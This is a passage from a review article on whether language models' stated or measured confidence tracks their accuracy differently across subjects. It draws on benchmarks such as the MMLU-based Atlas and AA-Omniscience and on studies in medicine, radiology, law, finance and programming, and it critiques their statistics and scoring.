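Some gaps within one model still look too large for chance. GPT-5.4 answered all 1,500 questions and had an AUROC of 0.818 on applied questions, where it made 29 errors, and 0.539 on formal reasoning, where it made 41. Judging roughly from the published intervals, the difference is four to five times its standard error. The Atlas allows 495 such comparisons (15 pairs of groups in each of 33 models), but chance would rarely produce a difference this large even among that many. The warning seems right for a model's whole profile but too strong for a large gap between two groups in which the model made many errors.

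Profiles can also change from one version to the next, and none of the 33 models is a current flagship. Claude Opus 4.1 had an AUROC of 0.636 on science, while Opus 4.7 had 0.816. These figures are imprecise because they are based on 18 and 11 errors, respectively.

To see where such gains come from, Cacioli compared successive models on the same questions, but only across all subjects combined. He looked at the questions that the older model got wrong with a confidence of at least 70.

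| Step | Overall AUROC | Confident errors by the older model | Share the newer model got right | Change in confidence on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 to 4.5 | 0.708 to 0.798 | 80 | 35% | −7.9 points |
| Gemma 3 27B to Gemma 4 31B | 0.565 to 0.771 | 321 | 83% | −2.7 points |

Opus 4.5 had become less confident in the mistakes it still made. Gemma 4, an open Google model, had mostly stopped making such mistakes, but it was almost as confident as its predecessor in those that remained. Its average confidence was 91 on the questions it newly got wrong. A model can apparently stop showing a weakness in a subject by learning more facts about it, without getting better at noticing what it doesn't know. The weakness could then return as soon as the questions get harder.

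### Science again, with token probabilities

Science also came last in Cacioli's earlier study of four small open models (Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B and two versions of Llama 3 8B). The models answered 5,000 TriviaQA questions in their own words. Cacioli measured their confidence by the average log-probability of the tokens in each answer, rather than asking them to state it as a number.

His measure was different as well. It is the share of the uncertainty about whether an answer is right that disappears once the confidence is known:

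$$\text{metacognitive information} = \frac{I(\text{correct};\ \text{confidence})}{H(\text{correct})}$$

Here $H$ is the entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty in bits, of whether an answer is right, and $I$ is the average reduction in that entropy from knowing the confidence. In the earlier example, six of the ten answers were right, which gives an entropy of 0.971 bits. Knowing the confidence lowers it to 0.649 bits on average, so the measure is (0.971 − 0.649)/0.971, or 0.33. The model that always gave a confidence of 0.6 would score zero.

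| Subject | Llama 3 Instruct | Mistral | Llama 3 Base | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pop culture and entertainment | 0.345 | 0.303 | 0.331 | 0.275 |
| Sports | 0.350 | 0.213 | 0.269 | 0.127 |
| Arts and literature | 0.314 | 0.213 | 0.324 | 0.191 |
| History and politics | 0.244 | 0.192 | 0.297 | 0.143 |
| Geography | 0.241 | 0.184 | 0.284 | 0.084 |
| Science and technology | 0.140 | 0.148 | 0.256 | 0.079 |

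Science and technology was the weakest subject for all four models. The gap to the next-weakest subject is large for Llama 3 Instruct but only 0.005 for Gemma 2. In an earlier version of the paper, before Cacioli corrected the grading, Gemma 2's weakest subject was geography. All four models answered the same 634 science questions, and two of them are versions of one model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent findings would be.

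Cacioli tested the practical effect of these scores by keeping only the most confident half of each model's answers. Accuracy rose by 26 points for Llama 3 Base, which scored 0.300 over all subjects, and by 17 points for Gemma 2, which scored 0.151. If the same relation holds within subjects, Gemma 2 would gain much less from withholding doubtful answers about science than about films.

Science was at or near the bottom in both studies, even though they used different models, question formats, signs of confidence and measures. That is some reason to think the weakness isn't specific to one test, but it isn't a replication. These four models are far smaller than the commercial ones people use for serious work, and results from one sign of confidence may not carry over to another. For 20 of the models in the Atlas, Cacioli also had results from a test in which the model chose to keep or withdraw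 each answer, and a model's AUROC on that test did not predict its AUROC on MMLU at all. TriviaQA has no professional subjects, so it can't be used to check the finding that the applied group came first.

### AA-Omniscience and its changing leaders

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark by Jackson and colleagues at the testing firm Artificial Analysis, covers professional fields. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. A system built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative publications, then revised or removed those that were ambiguous or too easy for leading models. Each question has a short, exact answer, such as a date or the name of a court case, and models answer without search tools. The benchmark therefore tests recall of facts, and a hospital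 or law firm can learn little from it about a model's judgement in a complicated case. All the questions are in English and many of the sources come from English-speaking countries, which matters especially in law.

A right answer earns one point and a wrong one costs one point. Partial answers and abstentions count as zero. With $c$ right answers, $p$ partly right ones, $i$ wrong ones and $a$ abstentions, the score is

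$$\text{Net score} = 100 \cdot \frac{c - i}{c + p + i + a}$$

The score runs from −100 to 100. A model whose chance of being right is $q$ gains $q - (1 - q) = 2q - 1$ points on average by answering a question, so answering raises its expected score only when $q$ is above one half. A model that declined every question would score zero.

At launch in November 2025, only three of the 36 models scored above zero. Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus came first with 4.8, but no model led in every subject. Jackson and colleagues reported in their announcement that Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering, and humanities and social sciences. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 led in business, and xAI's Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Grok 4 Fast ranked sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics.

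Some of these rankings may be due to chance. The three leading models were less than five points apart overall. For a model like Claude 4.1 Opus, the score on a 1,000-question domain would have a standard error of about 2.6 points, so another set of questions on the same topics could have produced a different leader.

Artificial Analysis has since moved to version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions on the same 42 topics. It removed 600 questions that it had published and others that had become too easy, corrected flawed questions, and added new ones. Scores from the two versions are not comparable. The new version averages 500 questions per domain and only about 71 per topic.

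The leaderboard on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page looked like this at the start of November 2026. Some models appear at more than one effort setting.

| Measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net score | Gemini 4 Carbon (high), 54 | Claude Opus 5.5 (max), 48 | Claude Fable 5.1 (max), 46 |
| Accuracy | Claude Fable 5.1 (max), 68% | Claude Fable 5.1 (xhigh), 67% | Claude Opus 5.5 (xhigh), 66% |
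| Lowest hallucination rate | Gemini 4 Argon (high), 4% | Gemini 4 Carbon (high), 11% | Command A+, 14% |

The rankings change quickly. In early September, on the old version, Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first with 44, one point ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. The lowest hallucination rate at that time, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, which shows that the rate means little unless it is read alongside accuracy. Google has also released a newer model, Gemini 4 Neon, since the November standings, and Artificial Analysis (2026) covered it on November 18.

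### Why the domain chart can't locate weak self-knowledge

Artificial Analysis also publishes a chart of net scores by domain, with green for the highest score in each domain and red for the lowest. A red cell for law isn't enough to show that a model doesn't know its limits in law.

One problem is that the net score mixes knowledge with self-knowledge. Let $A$ be accuracy and $H$ the hallucination rate, both as fractions. Wrong answers then make up a share $H(1 - A)$ of all questions, so

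$$\text{Net score} = 100\,\bigl[A - H(1 - A)\bigr]$$

A model can raise its net score by knowing more or by guessing less. Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46, which implies a hallucination rate of about 70%. Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 11% and a net score of 54, which implies an accuracy of about 59%. The eight-point difference in net score does not show how differently the two models behave when they lack the answer. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate of all but was not among the top three on net score, so its accuracy must have been below 49%.

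Soon after the benchmark's launch, Google's Gemini 3 Pro took first place with 13 points. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* attributes this mainly to its accuracy, which was 14 percentage points higher than Grok 4's 39%. Its score and accuracy imply that Gemini 3 Pro gave wrong answers to roughly 85% of the questions it failed to answer correctly. It therefore led a benchmark meant to penalise guessing even though it guessed about as often as GPT-5, whose rate was 81%.

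The same mixing happens within one model's results. Suppose a model gets 60% of health questions right and guesses wrongly on half of the rest, while in law it gets 45% right and guesses wrongly on only 9% of the rest. Its net score is 40 in both domains, although its self-knowledge is much worse in health. Artificial Analysis avoids this in its overall intelligence index by counting accuracy and the hallucination rate as separate components. A reader interested in one domain would need both numbers for that domain.

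The other problem is the colouring, which compares each model only with other models in the same domain. Consider three invented models.

| Model | Net score in law | Net score in health | Colour in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | −10 | green |
| B | 20 | −30 | between |
| C | 0 | −50 | red |

All three models are 50 points worse in health than in law, but the two columns look identical on the chart because every domain has a green cell and a red one, however good or bad the models are as a group. The chart can show that a model's standing among its competitors changes between domains, which is useful for choosing a model, but it cannot show that models in general, or any one model, do worse in health than in law.

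Publishing the raw scores would solve only part of this problem. Jackson and colleagues selected questions for difficulty, but the questions may not be equally hard in every domain. A low net score in law might mean only that the law questions were harder.

### The same probabilities in different settings

In all of these tests, the questions change with the subject. If a model's stated confidence is less informative in one subject, the cause might be what the model knows or how it tends to talk about that subject. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) kept the numbers the same and changed only the setting. They gave nine models lists of probabilities, presented as another system's prediction of some event, and asked the models to put the prediction into words. Each model picked one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally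 unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the prediction was. The settings were floods, cancer, severe drug reactions, gambling, restaurant recommendations and hikes to see the northern lights.

Their calibration score runs from 0 to 1 and measures whether a model's phrases rise in step with the numbers. It deducts points for phrases the model never uses. This is a looser meaning of calibration than usual. For most models, the score changed with the setting even though the numbers did not. No setting was consistently better or worse, and neither the stakes nor the number of people affected had a systematic effect.

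GPT-5.4 was largely unaffected by the setting. It scored 0.96 for likelihood, while the next-best model, Qwen3-32B, scored 0.78. It scored only 0.37 for describing how certain a prediction was, and no model scored above 0.40. The scoring method may partly explain these low scores, since GPT-5.4 rose to 0.57 when Cerda-Mardini and colleagues measured certainty by the spread of the probabilities instead. Six of the nine models had eight billion parameters or fewer, so the large effects of setting may mostly occur in small models.

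This experiment can't contradict the Atlas, because the models were describing someone else's probabilities rather than judging their own answers, but it does help explain differences between subjects. If the setting shifts each model's wording in its own direction, wording alone is unlikely to explain why applied questions ranked first on average across 33 models. For a single model, wording is a more plausible explanation, and a tester could easily mistake a habit of phrasing for a gap in self-knowledge. That seems less likely with GPT-5.4, whose wording hardly changed between cancer and restaurants, yet whose AUROC in the Atlas fell from 0.818 on applied questions to 0.539 on formal reasoning. This is only indirect evidence that the gap is real, because choosing a phrase for a given number is a different task from rating one's own answer.

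### Which differences hold across models

The best-supported difference is that models had a higher AUROC on applied and professional MMLU questions than on formal reasoning or natural science. In the published scores, this was true of 27 of the 33 models for formal reasoning and 28 for natural science. Gemma 3 models account for six of the eleven exceptions, and their confidence was a weak or useless guide to correctness in every group, so the subject could make little difference. All the Claude and Gemini models followed the pattern in both comparisons.

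The 33 models provide less evidence than their number suggests, because many are closely related and all answered questions from the same set of 1,500. If the 250 applied questions happened to include many whose difficulty is easy to spot, every model would have benefited. Partly for this reason, Cacioli limits his claim to MMLU and his one prompt, and suggests repeating the test on a benchmark such as GPQA, a set of very hard questions in biology, physics and chemistry. But GPQA has no professional subjects, so it could not show whether models' self-knowledge is still better in those subjects. AA-Omniscience, which covers law and health as well as science, would be a better test if the models also had to state their confidence.

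The weakness in science is less certain. Two quite different studies support it, but in the larger one science was reliably worse than only the applied group, and in the smaller one the margin was tiny for two of the four models. The order of the groups in between is unknown.

AA-Omniscience found that the best model overall is not always the best in a given domain. Its domain results use the net score, so we can't tell whether the leader in health knows more about health or is better at admitting what it doesn't know. None of these tests shows whether models judge their own answers better in medicine than in law, because the Atlas groups the two together and the AA-Omniscience chart doesn't allow comparisons between domains.

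## Evidence from medicine, law, finance and programming

Even a separate score for medicine or law is an average over many specialties, and most professionals work in only one or two of them. Several medical studies score confidence by specialty, and there is some older evidence of a similar kind in law. The one study of programming has serious faults, and a large recent test in finance measured accuracy but not self-knowledge.

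### Stated confidence across medical specialties

Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, compared 20 specialties. They gave six commercial models the same 100 randomly drawn questions per specialty from MedMCQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. Each model answered, then saw its answer again and rated it from 0 to 100.

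Averaged over the six models, ECE was about 0.088 across all 20 specialties, but it ranged from 0.041 for skin questions to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were systematically overconfident. Calibration varied more across specialties for some models than for others.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean ECE | Standard deviation of ECE across specialties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 | 0.019 |
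| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 | 0.030 |
| GPT-5 mini | 88.6% | 0.091 | 0.038 |
| GPT-5 nano | 84.6% | 0.092 | 0.040 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 | 0.034 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 | 0.063 |

Some of this variation must be chance, because 100 questions is a small sample for measuring ECE. If a perfectly calibrated model gave 60 answers at 95% confidence, 30 at 85% and 10 at 75%, its measured ECE would still average about 0.04 by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.02. The result for skin is therefore about what perfect calibration would produce. Claude Sonnet 4.5's calibration may not differ between specialties at all, since its standard deviation of 0.019 is no larger than chance would produce. GPT-4o's standard deviation is three times as large, so at least some of its differences are probably real.

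The specialty itself may not cause these differences in overconfidence. Skin questions also had the highest accuracy, and social and preventive medicine the lowest. A model that is about equally confident in every specialty will be most overconfident where it makes the most mistakes. Boie and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for difficulty or run significance tests. All six models also answered the same 100 questions in each specialty, so a batch of ambiguous questions in preventive medicine would have lowered every model's score. The finding is a good reason to test preventive medicine separately, but it needs repeating with new questions and newer models, since all six have been superseded.

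Results from the previous generation of models were much worse. *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 655 questions from licensing exams in five specialties, plus two rewordings of each. The models divided 100 points of confidence among the four options. Their average confidence was 76.1% when they were right and 74.4% when they were wrong. Less accurate models tended to be more confident. Qwen2-7B, which got 46% right, was slightly more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

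GPT-4o had one of the largest gaps in confidence, averaging 64.4% when right and 59.0% when wrong. If the published standard deviations are accurate and confidence is normally distributed, that gap corresponds to an AUROC of only about 0.60. The model's accuracy varied between specialties, from 84.4% in psychiatry to 70.9% in internal medicine and in surgery. But Omar and colleagues draw their conclusions about confidence from all five specialties together, so a psychiatrist can't tell from them whether the model's confidence is any more useful in psychiatry.

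A model can be significantly more confident in its right answers than its wrong ones, yet its confidence ratings may still catch few of its mistakes. *Performance of the Large Language Models*, a study of the Chinese nurse licensing exam, asked four models to rate their confidence in their answers and counted 8 or more as high. GPT-4o gave high confidence to 165 of its 166 right answers and 67 of its 71 wrong ones. The difference is statistically significant, but withholding every answer rated below 8 would have caught only four of the 71 errors. Gemini 2.0 Pro made only 32 errors, but the same rule would have caught just two of them.

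### When calibration and discrimination favour different models

A specialty can also look good on one measure of self-knowledge and bad on another. Testoni and Calixto (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, compared ten open models on 1,810 questions from 11 specialties, with 145 questions in each of six common specialties and between 106 and 372 in each of five less common ones. For most of their analysis they did not ask the models for a confidence. They put each question to a model ten times and calculated how much the answers disagreed. If $p_k$ is the share of the ten answers that chose option $k$, the disagreement is the entropy

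$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Semantic entropy is zero when all ten answers agree, 0.88 bits when seven give one option and three another, and 1 bit when they split evenly between two. Higher entropy means lower confidence. Semantic entropy performed better than token probabilities and stated confidence for almost every model, though it requires ten times as many answers.

The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, had the best discrimination and some of the worst calibration. In obstetrics and gynaecology it got only about 51% of questions right, yet it had the highest AUROC of any model shown. In paediatrics, DeepSeek-R1 70B was the most accurate model, at about 89%, but Llama 3.1 70B, at about 85%, was much better calibrated.

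Testoni and Calixto see the small model as reliably uncertain when it lacks the answer. That may be partly right, but AUROC also depends on which mistakes a model makes. Many of a weak model's mistakes are plain guesses, which vary when the question is repeated. A strong model gets most of those questions right, so more of its remaining mistakes are ones it makes every time. The small model's higher AUROC therefore doesn't mean it would be better at spotting the strong model's errors.

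Training a model on medical text did not reliably improve its uncertainty estimates. OpenBioLLM 70B, a version of Llama trained on biomedical material, estimated its uncertainty well in some specialties, such as biomedical engineering, but poorly in others, such as cardiology and infectious diseases.

Speech and language pathology shows how the answer key can affect such a test. All ten models got between 27% and 35% of these questions right, when guessing would give 25%. The same models scored as high as 93% in clinical psychology, and in the other specialties the large models scored far higher than the small ones. Testoni and Calixto note that the dataset's creators found the same thing. The low scores may reflect a real gap in what the models know, but because they are so uniform, they could also mean that many of the official answers are wrong. If so, the models would look badly overconfident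 in this specialty even when their confidence was justified.

Testoni and Calixto also tried conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible answers instead of one. The sets are meant to contain the right answer 90% of the time on average. The table gives the share of questions for which they did.

| Specialty | Llama 3.1 70B | DeepSeek-R1 70B | OpenBioLLM 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiology | 83.4% | 94.5% | 92.4% |
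| Gastroenterology | 83.4% | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Infectious diseases | 83.3% | 92.4% | 86.2% |
| Neurology | 85.4% | 95.2% | 91.0% |
| Obstetrics and gynaecology | 89.7% | 93.1% | 89.7% |
| Paediatrics | 87.6% | 96.5% | 92.4% |
| All six | 85.5% | 93.8% | 90.1% |

OpenBioLLM met the 90% target overall but missed it in three of the six specialties, most clearly in infectious diseases. That shortfall could easily be luck, so it doesn't clearly show an average hiding a weak subject. With 145 questions per specialty, the 86.2% in infectious diseases means that 125 sets contained the right answer, when the target called for about 130. Llama's shortfall over all 870 questions is too large to explain by luck, but an overall score would have revealed it.

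These models date from 2023 to early 2025. The study also includes a smaller analysis of three OpenAI models, the newest of which is GPT-4.1, so none of the models tested in the study is close to a current flagship.

### Differences between kinds of medical question

Besides specialty, Testoni and Calixto sorted their medical questions by the type of answer required, such as a diagnosis, a treatment or a definition. Definitions were the easiest type, and questions about procedures and operations were among the hardest. On the harder types, the models generally made more mistakes and their confidence was a poorer guide to which answers were right. OpenBioLLM was the only model to get more than 70% of the questions about procedures and operations right, but it also had the worst calibration and discrimination of all the models on those questions.

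Models can also be overconfident on medical questions written to defeat habitual reasoning. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* tested models that are now old and measured their confidence by how much their repeated answers agreed. OpenAI's o1, Gemini and two DeepSeek models were all overconfident despite low accuracy, and smaller models were even more overconfident.

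BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions "somewhat" or "highly" problematic* summarises an audit in which researchers put 50 everyday health questions to each of five chatbots in February 2025. They rated half of the 250 answers problematic, including 20% that were highly problematic. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on stem cells, athletic performance and nutrition. The audit scored the quality of the answers but not the chatbots' confidence. It recorded only two refusals, on anabolic steroids and alternative cancer treatments. The chatbots therefore almost never abstained in the topics where their answers were worst.

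The researchers designed the audit's questions to push chatbots towards misinformation, so ordinary questions would probably produce fewer bad answers. Newer versions have since replaced the chatbots. According to PsyPost's *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test returning inaccurate and fabricated advice*, the audit used Grok 2 and Gemini 2.0, which were only months old at the time, and ChatGPT 3.5, from 2022.

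### Questions with no right answer

Most medical exams guarantee that one of the options is correct, but real cases offer no such guarantee. Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues built a benchmark, MetaMedQA, in which some questions lack the right option and others can't be answered at all. In their 2025 paper, *Large Language Models Lack Essential Metacognition for Reliable Medical Reasoning*, they argued that the models of the time could not recognise such questions.

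A newer model does much better. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 nano, a small model from 2025, and GPT-5.5 on the benchmark's 1,373 questions.

| Measure | GPT-4.1 nano | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56.4% | 84.9% |
| Average confidence | 79.7% | 91.2% |
| ECE | 0.276 | 0.062 |
| Brier score | 0.318 | 0.112 |
| Confidence AUROC | 0.582 | 0.819 |
| Missing answers recognised | 19.1% | 67.8% |
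| Unanswerable questions recognised | 25.9% | 56.2% |

GPT-4.1 nano's Brier score was worse than the 0.25 it would have received for stating 50% confidence every time. GPT-5.5 did better on every measure, but it is both larger and newer, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of a year's progress. GPT-5.5 still failed to recognise 44% of the unanswerable questions, and its average confidence in its wrong answers was high. A summary giving only its ECE of 0.062 and AUROC of 0.819 would look reassuring, because the weakness appears only when the tester scores the unanswerable questions separately.

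*CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on three sets of medical questions, replacing the correct option with a way to abstain. The sets came from Indian entrance exams, US licensing exams, and difficult real cases published by the Journal of the American Medical Association. The models abstained least often on the real cases, where a careful doctor would probably have abstained most often. On these cases, with three wrong options on offer, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the above" about half the time and GPT-4o about 30% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

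The wording of the option had a large effect. When it read "I don't know" instead of "None of the above", GPT-5.2 chose it in only 25% of the same cases. When it read "I need assistance", GPT-5.2 chose it in 20%. Guo and colleagues then offered "None of the above" and "I don't know" together, and told the models to choose "I don't know" if they were not certain enough to decide. On average, the 17 models chose "I don't know" for 5% of the real cases and a wrong diagnosis or treatment for 71%. GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" less than 1% of the time in every set.

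Adding the option to abstain sometimes led to more wrong choices. When GPT-5.2 answered directly, its share of wrong choices rose by 3 percentage points on the real cases and fell by 2 on the US exam questions. When it wrote out its reasoning first, the share fell by 6 points on the real cases and rose by 7 on the exam questions. These shifts are small, and the OpenAI models received only 400 questions from each set, but they make it unsafe to assume that an abstention rule that works on exam questions will work on real cases.

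Guo and colleagues call the gap between accuracy and abstention a "humility deficit" and found that it generally grew with model size. The name is slightly too strong, because a model must rule out every other option to choose "None of the above", and it may fail because it holds a false belief about one of them rather than because it is reluctant to abstain. The drop from 50% to 25% is better evidence about willingness to abstain, because only the wording of the option changed. The real cases came from specialist journals in fields such as dermatology and ophthalmology, but Guo and colleagues did not report abstention by specialty.

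### Radiology

The most recent medical test with a human comparison is RadLE 2.0, a set of 200 radiology cases from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India. For each case, a model either gives a diagnosis and rates its confidence from 0 to 4, or declines to answer. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* explains that a confident right answer earns full points, a confident wrong one loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. Radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best of 16 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

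Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy, close to the radiologists', but scored below Fable 5. Fable 5 made fewer correct diagnoses, so its lead must have come from confidence that better matched whether its answers were right, or from declining when it would have been wrong. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was best at recognising which cases to hand to a human. Models trained for medicine tried to diagnose nearly every case and were often wrong, usually with medium or high confidence. As with OpenBioLLM, medical training doesn't seem to have given them better self-knowledge.

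Fable 5 and Muse Spark 1.1 are 2026 models, so this is better evidence about current systems than most of the studies above. But RadLE's main score mixes accuracy with self-knowledge, as the net score in AA-Omniscience does. The published rankings also cover radiology as a whole, so a chest specialist can't use them to find out whether a model's confidence is more reliable for lungs than for bones.

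Results can also depend on the task. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* examined how well models handle written radiology reports for patients. The correlation between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy was never above 0.124. Grok rated its confidence at 10, the top score, for 69% of its answers, and GPT-4o mini rated its confidence at 9 for 84%. Scores that vary so little can't separate good answers from bad ones. The GPT and Claude models in this study are much older than those in RadLE, so it isn't clear how much of the difference is due to the task.

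How much such a test can reveal also depends on the size of the penalty. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) used the Spanish residency exam, where candidates may leave questions blank. Under its marking rules, answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 25%. Each question has four options, so the most likely one always has a probability of at least 25%, and a model that trusted its own probabilities would never leave a blank. The researchers therefore had to estimate the true chance from how often the model was right at a similar confidence on seven other exam papers. Even then, a model that is usually right has little to gain by abstaining. RadLE is a harder test of self-knowledge because a confident error loses as many points as a confident right answer gains.

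### Law

The main study of self-knowledge in law, *Large Legal Fictions* by Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, dates from 2024 and is now old. It asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 factual questions about randomly chosen US federal court cases. GPT-4 gave false answers 58% of the time and Llama 2 88%, and the other two fell in between. Mistakes were least common for Supreme Court cases and most common for cases from district courts, the lowest level. Among the appeals courts, the models did better on those covering New York and California than on those in the middle of the country.

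Dahl and colleagues also compared confidence with accuracy and found that the models' confidence did not always show when they were inventing law. Calibration was generally poorer on harder tasks and on questions about lower courts. A lawyer who mostly handles district court cases would therefore have received more false answers and less reliable confidence than a score for "US case law" suggested. These results come from four models that nobody would now choose for legal work.

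Legal research tools are meant to reduce such errors by finding relevant documents before they answer. Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested several of them on about 200 questions in *Hallucination-Free?* (2024). Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each gave false or unsupported answers to about 17% of the questions, but Lexis+ AI answered about 65% correctly, while Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers, including refusals, to more than 60%. Lexis+ AI therefore gave false or unsupported answers to roughly half of the questions it failed to answer correctly, compared with a fifth for Ask Practical Law AI. Ask Practical Law AI guessed less when it lacked an answer, but it was also far less useful. The researchers did not ask the tools how confident they were, and the tools' makers have changed them since.

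For newer models, the evidence on law comes mostly from general benchmarks. The Atlas found better discrimination on professional questions but did not report law separately, and the domain scores in AA-Omniscience mix accuracy with guessing. Current results that measure both confidence and accuracy by court, jurisdiction or branch of law are hard to find. The 2024 results can help a law firm choose which areas to test, but they are not a reliable estimate of how today's models will perform.

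### Finance

In September 2026, news reports said that AI chatbots got 57% of financial questions wrong. The figure comes from "Artificial Authority", a report by Saturn, a UK company that sells AI tools to financial advice firms. *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) reports that Saturn asked 18 models 121 questions five times each, on topics such as mortgages, pensions, student loans and inheritance tax. The 57% figure excludes one retired model.

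Average accuracy for the other 17 was 43%. It was 54% on the easiest questions and 12% on the hardest, which combined several tax rules and asked for exact figures. The best model, Claude Opus 5 with reasoning, passed 61% of the time overall and 33% on hard questions. Free models failed 63% of the time and paid ones 49%.

The 57% failure rate can't be compared with a hallucination rate from another benchmark, because an answer failed if it left out any required figure, rule, warning or deadline. Leaving out a required figure, limit or deadline accounted for 18.4% of the failures, and other kinds of incomplete answer for 37.1%. Together these made up more than half of the failures, or about 32 of every 100 answers. Invented rules made up 6.1% of the failures, or between 3 and 4 of every 100 answers. An incomplete answer about pensions can still cost someone money, but it isn't the same as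 a confident falsehood. Saturn also has some interest in a high failure rate, because its customers are financial advisers, who compete with free chatbots.

The models are recent, but the reported results include no measure of confidence or abstention. Randall says only that wrong answers came in the same fluent, authoritative tone as right ones. That suggests users had no useful warning, but it doesn't show whether the models would have reported lower confidence in their wrong answers if asked. The results are also grouped by difficulty and type of model, not by financial topic, so we don't know whether chatbots are more reliable on mortgages than on inheritance tax.

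Saturn may already have the data for a first answer, because it asked every question five times and the medical studies found that agreement among repeated answers is a usable sign of confidence. If a model's five answers about inheritance tax disagreed more when they were wrong, the disagreement could serve as a warning. Until someone does this analysis or collects the models' stated confidence, the Saturn test is evidence only about accuracy.

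### Programming

Programming languages are useful subjects to compare because some are widely used and others hardly at all. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) tested six models on multiple-choice questions about each of 37 languages. The Dunning-Kruger effect is the tendency of people with little skill to overestimate their performance. The models gave a confidence between 0 and 1 with every answer, and the researchers used the standard definition of overconfidence, which is average confidence minus accuracy.

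They report that the models were more overconfident in rare languages such as COBOL, Prolog and Ceylon, and well calibrated or even underconfident in Python and JavaScript. Weaker models, such as Mistral 7B and Phi-3, overestimated themselves more than GPT-4o did. Ceylon had only 90 questions, but most languages, including COBOL and Python, had 1,000, so comparing those two involves far larger samples than the medical specialties had.

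The pattern is plausible, but it needs no special explanation. As in the drug-dosing example, a model that states the same confidence everywhere will be underconfident where it is usually right, as in Python, and overconfident where it is often wrong, as in COBOL. The cause makes no difference to a COBOL programmer, but it matters to a tester, because a separate correction for each language may be enough to fix flat confidence. The study did not report whether, within a language, the model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. If it is not, no such correction could fix that.

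The statistics meant to support the finding have worse problems. The main tables use the difference between stated confidence and relative confidence, rather than confidence minus accuracy. To measure relative confidence, the researchers repeatedly asked the model which of two questions it was more confident of answering, then turned its choices into a ranking. The difference between the two was larger where accuracy was higher, with a correlation of 0.775. If this difference measured overconfidence, as the tables' captions say, that would be the opposite of a Dunning-Kruger effect. At one point the researchers themselves note that overestimation was higher for the stronger models and languages.

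The relative scores can't show overconfidence because the researchers rescaled them so that the lowest became 0 and the highest 1, whatever the model's actual chance of being right. A model that got 95% of its questions right could still have an average relative score near 0.5 and look badly underconfident. This may be why the strongest models appeared underconfident in the study.

One table also seems to contain a copying error. It gives the same correlations and p-values for a comparison across languages and for one across models. The p-values fit the 37 languages, but there were only six models. With six data points, a correlation of 0.775 would have a p-value of about 0.07, but the published value is about 2 × 10⁻⁸.

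The evidence on rarity is also unclear. The study reports a correlation of 0.797 between a language's position in GitHub's popularity ranking and the models' "perceived performance", which is their confidence before subtracting accuracy. The models could have been more confident in rare languages or in popular ones, depending on which way the ranking runs. Either way, accuracy figures would be needed to show that the models were more overconfident in rare languages.

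The useful part of the study is therefore its direct comparison of confidence with accuracy, which supports the modest conclusion that these models' stated confidence did not fall enough when they moved from common languages to rare ones. GPT-4o and o1 date from 2024, and the other four models are similar in age or older. Current models are better at the rare languages and may no longer show the same gap between confidence and accuracy, so anyone who relies on one for COBOL will need to measure it again.

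The questions were also multiple choice, while most programmers ask models to write code. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* includes a smaller code-writing experiment in eight languages and reports a weaker effect, but the experiment appears to use the same doubtful measure. It would be fairly easy to repeat, since running a program against a set of tests gives a quick, if imperfect, check on whether the model's confidence was justified.

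## Why a model judges its knowledge better in some subjects than in others

Few tests have been designed to show why a model's self-knowledge differs between subjects. Researchers have suggested several causes, including facts that are rare in training text, names that seem familiar, training that rewards guessing, and answers that take several steps of reasoning. A simpler explanation is that some subjects have harder questions. These explanations overlap, but they imply overconfidence in different places.

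### Facts that training text mentions only once

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace many wrong answers to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. The result is a base model, which developers train further to make an assistant. Their argument assumes that the text contains no errors, which makes the model's task easier than it is in practice.

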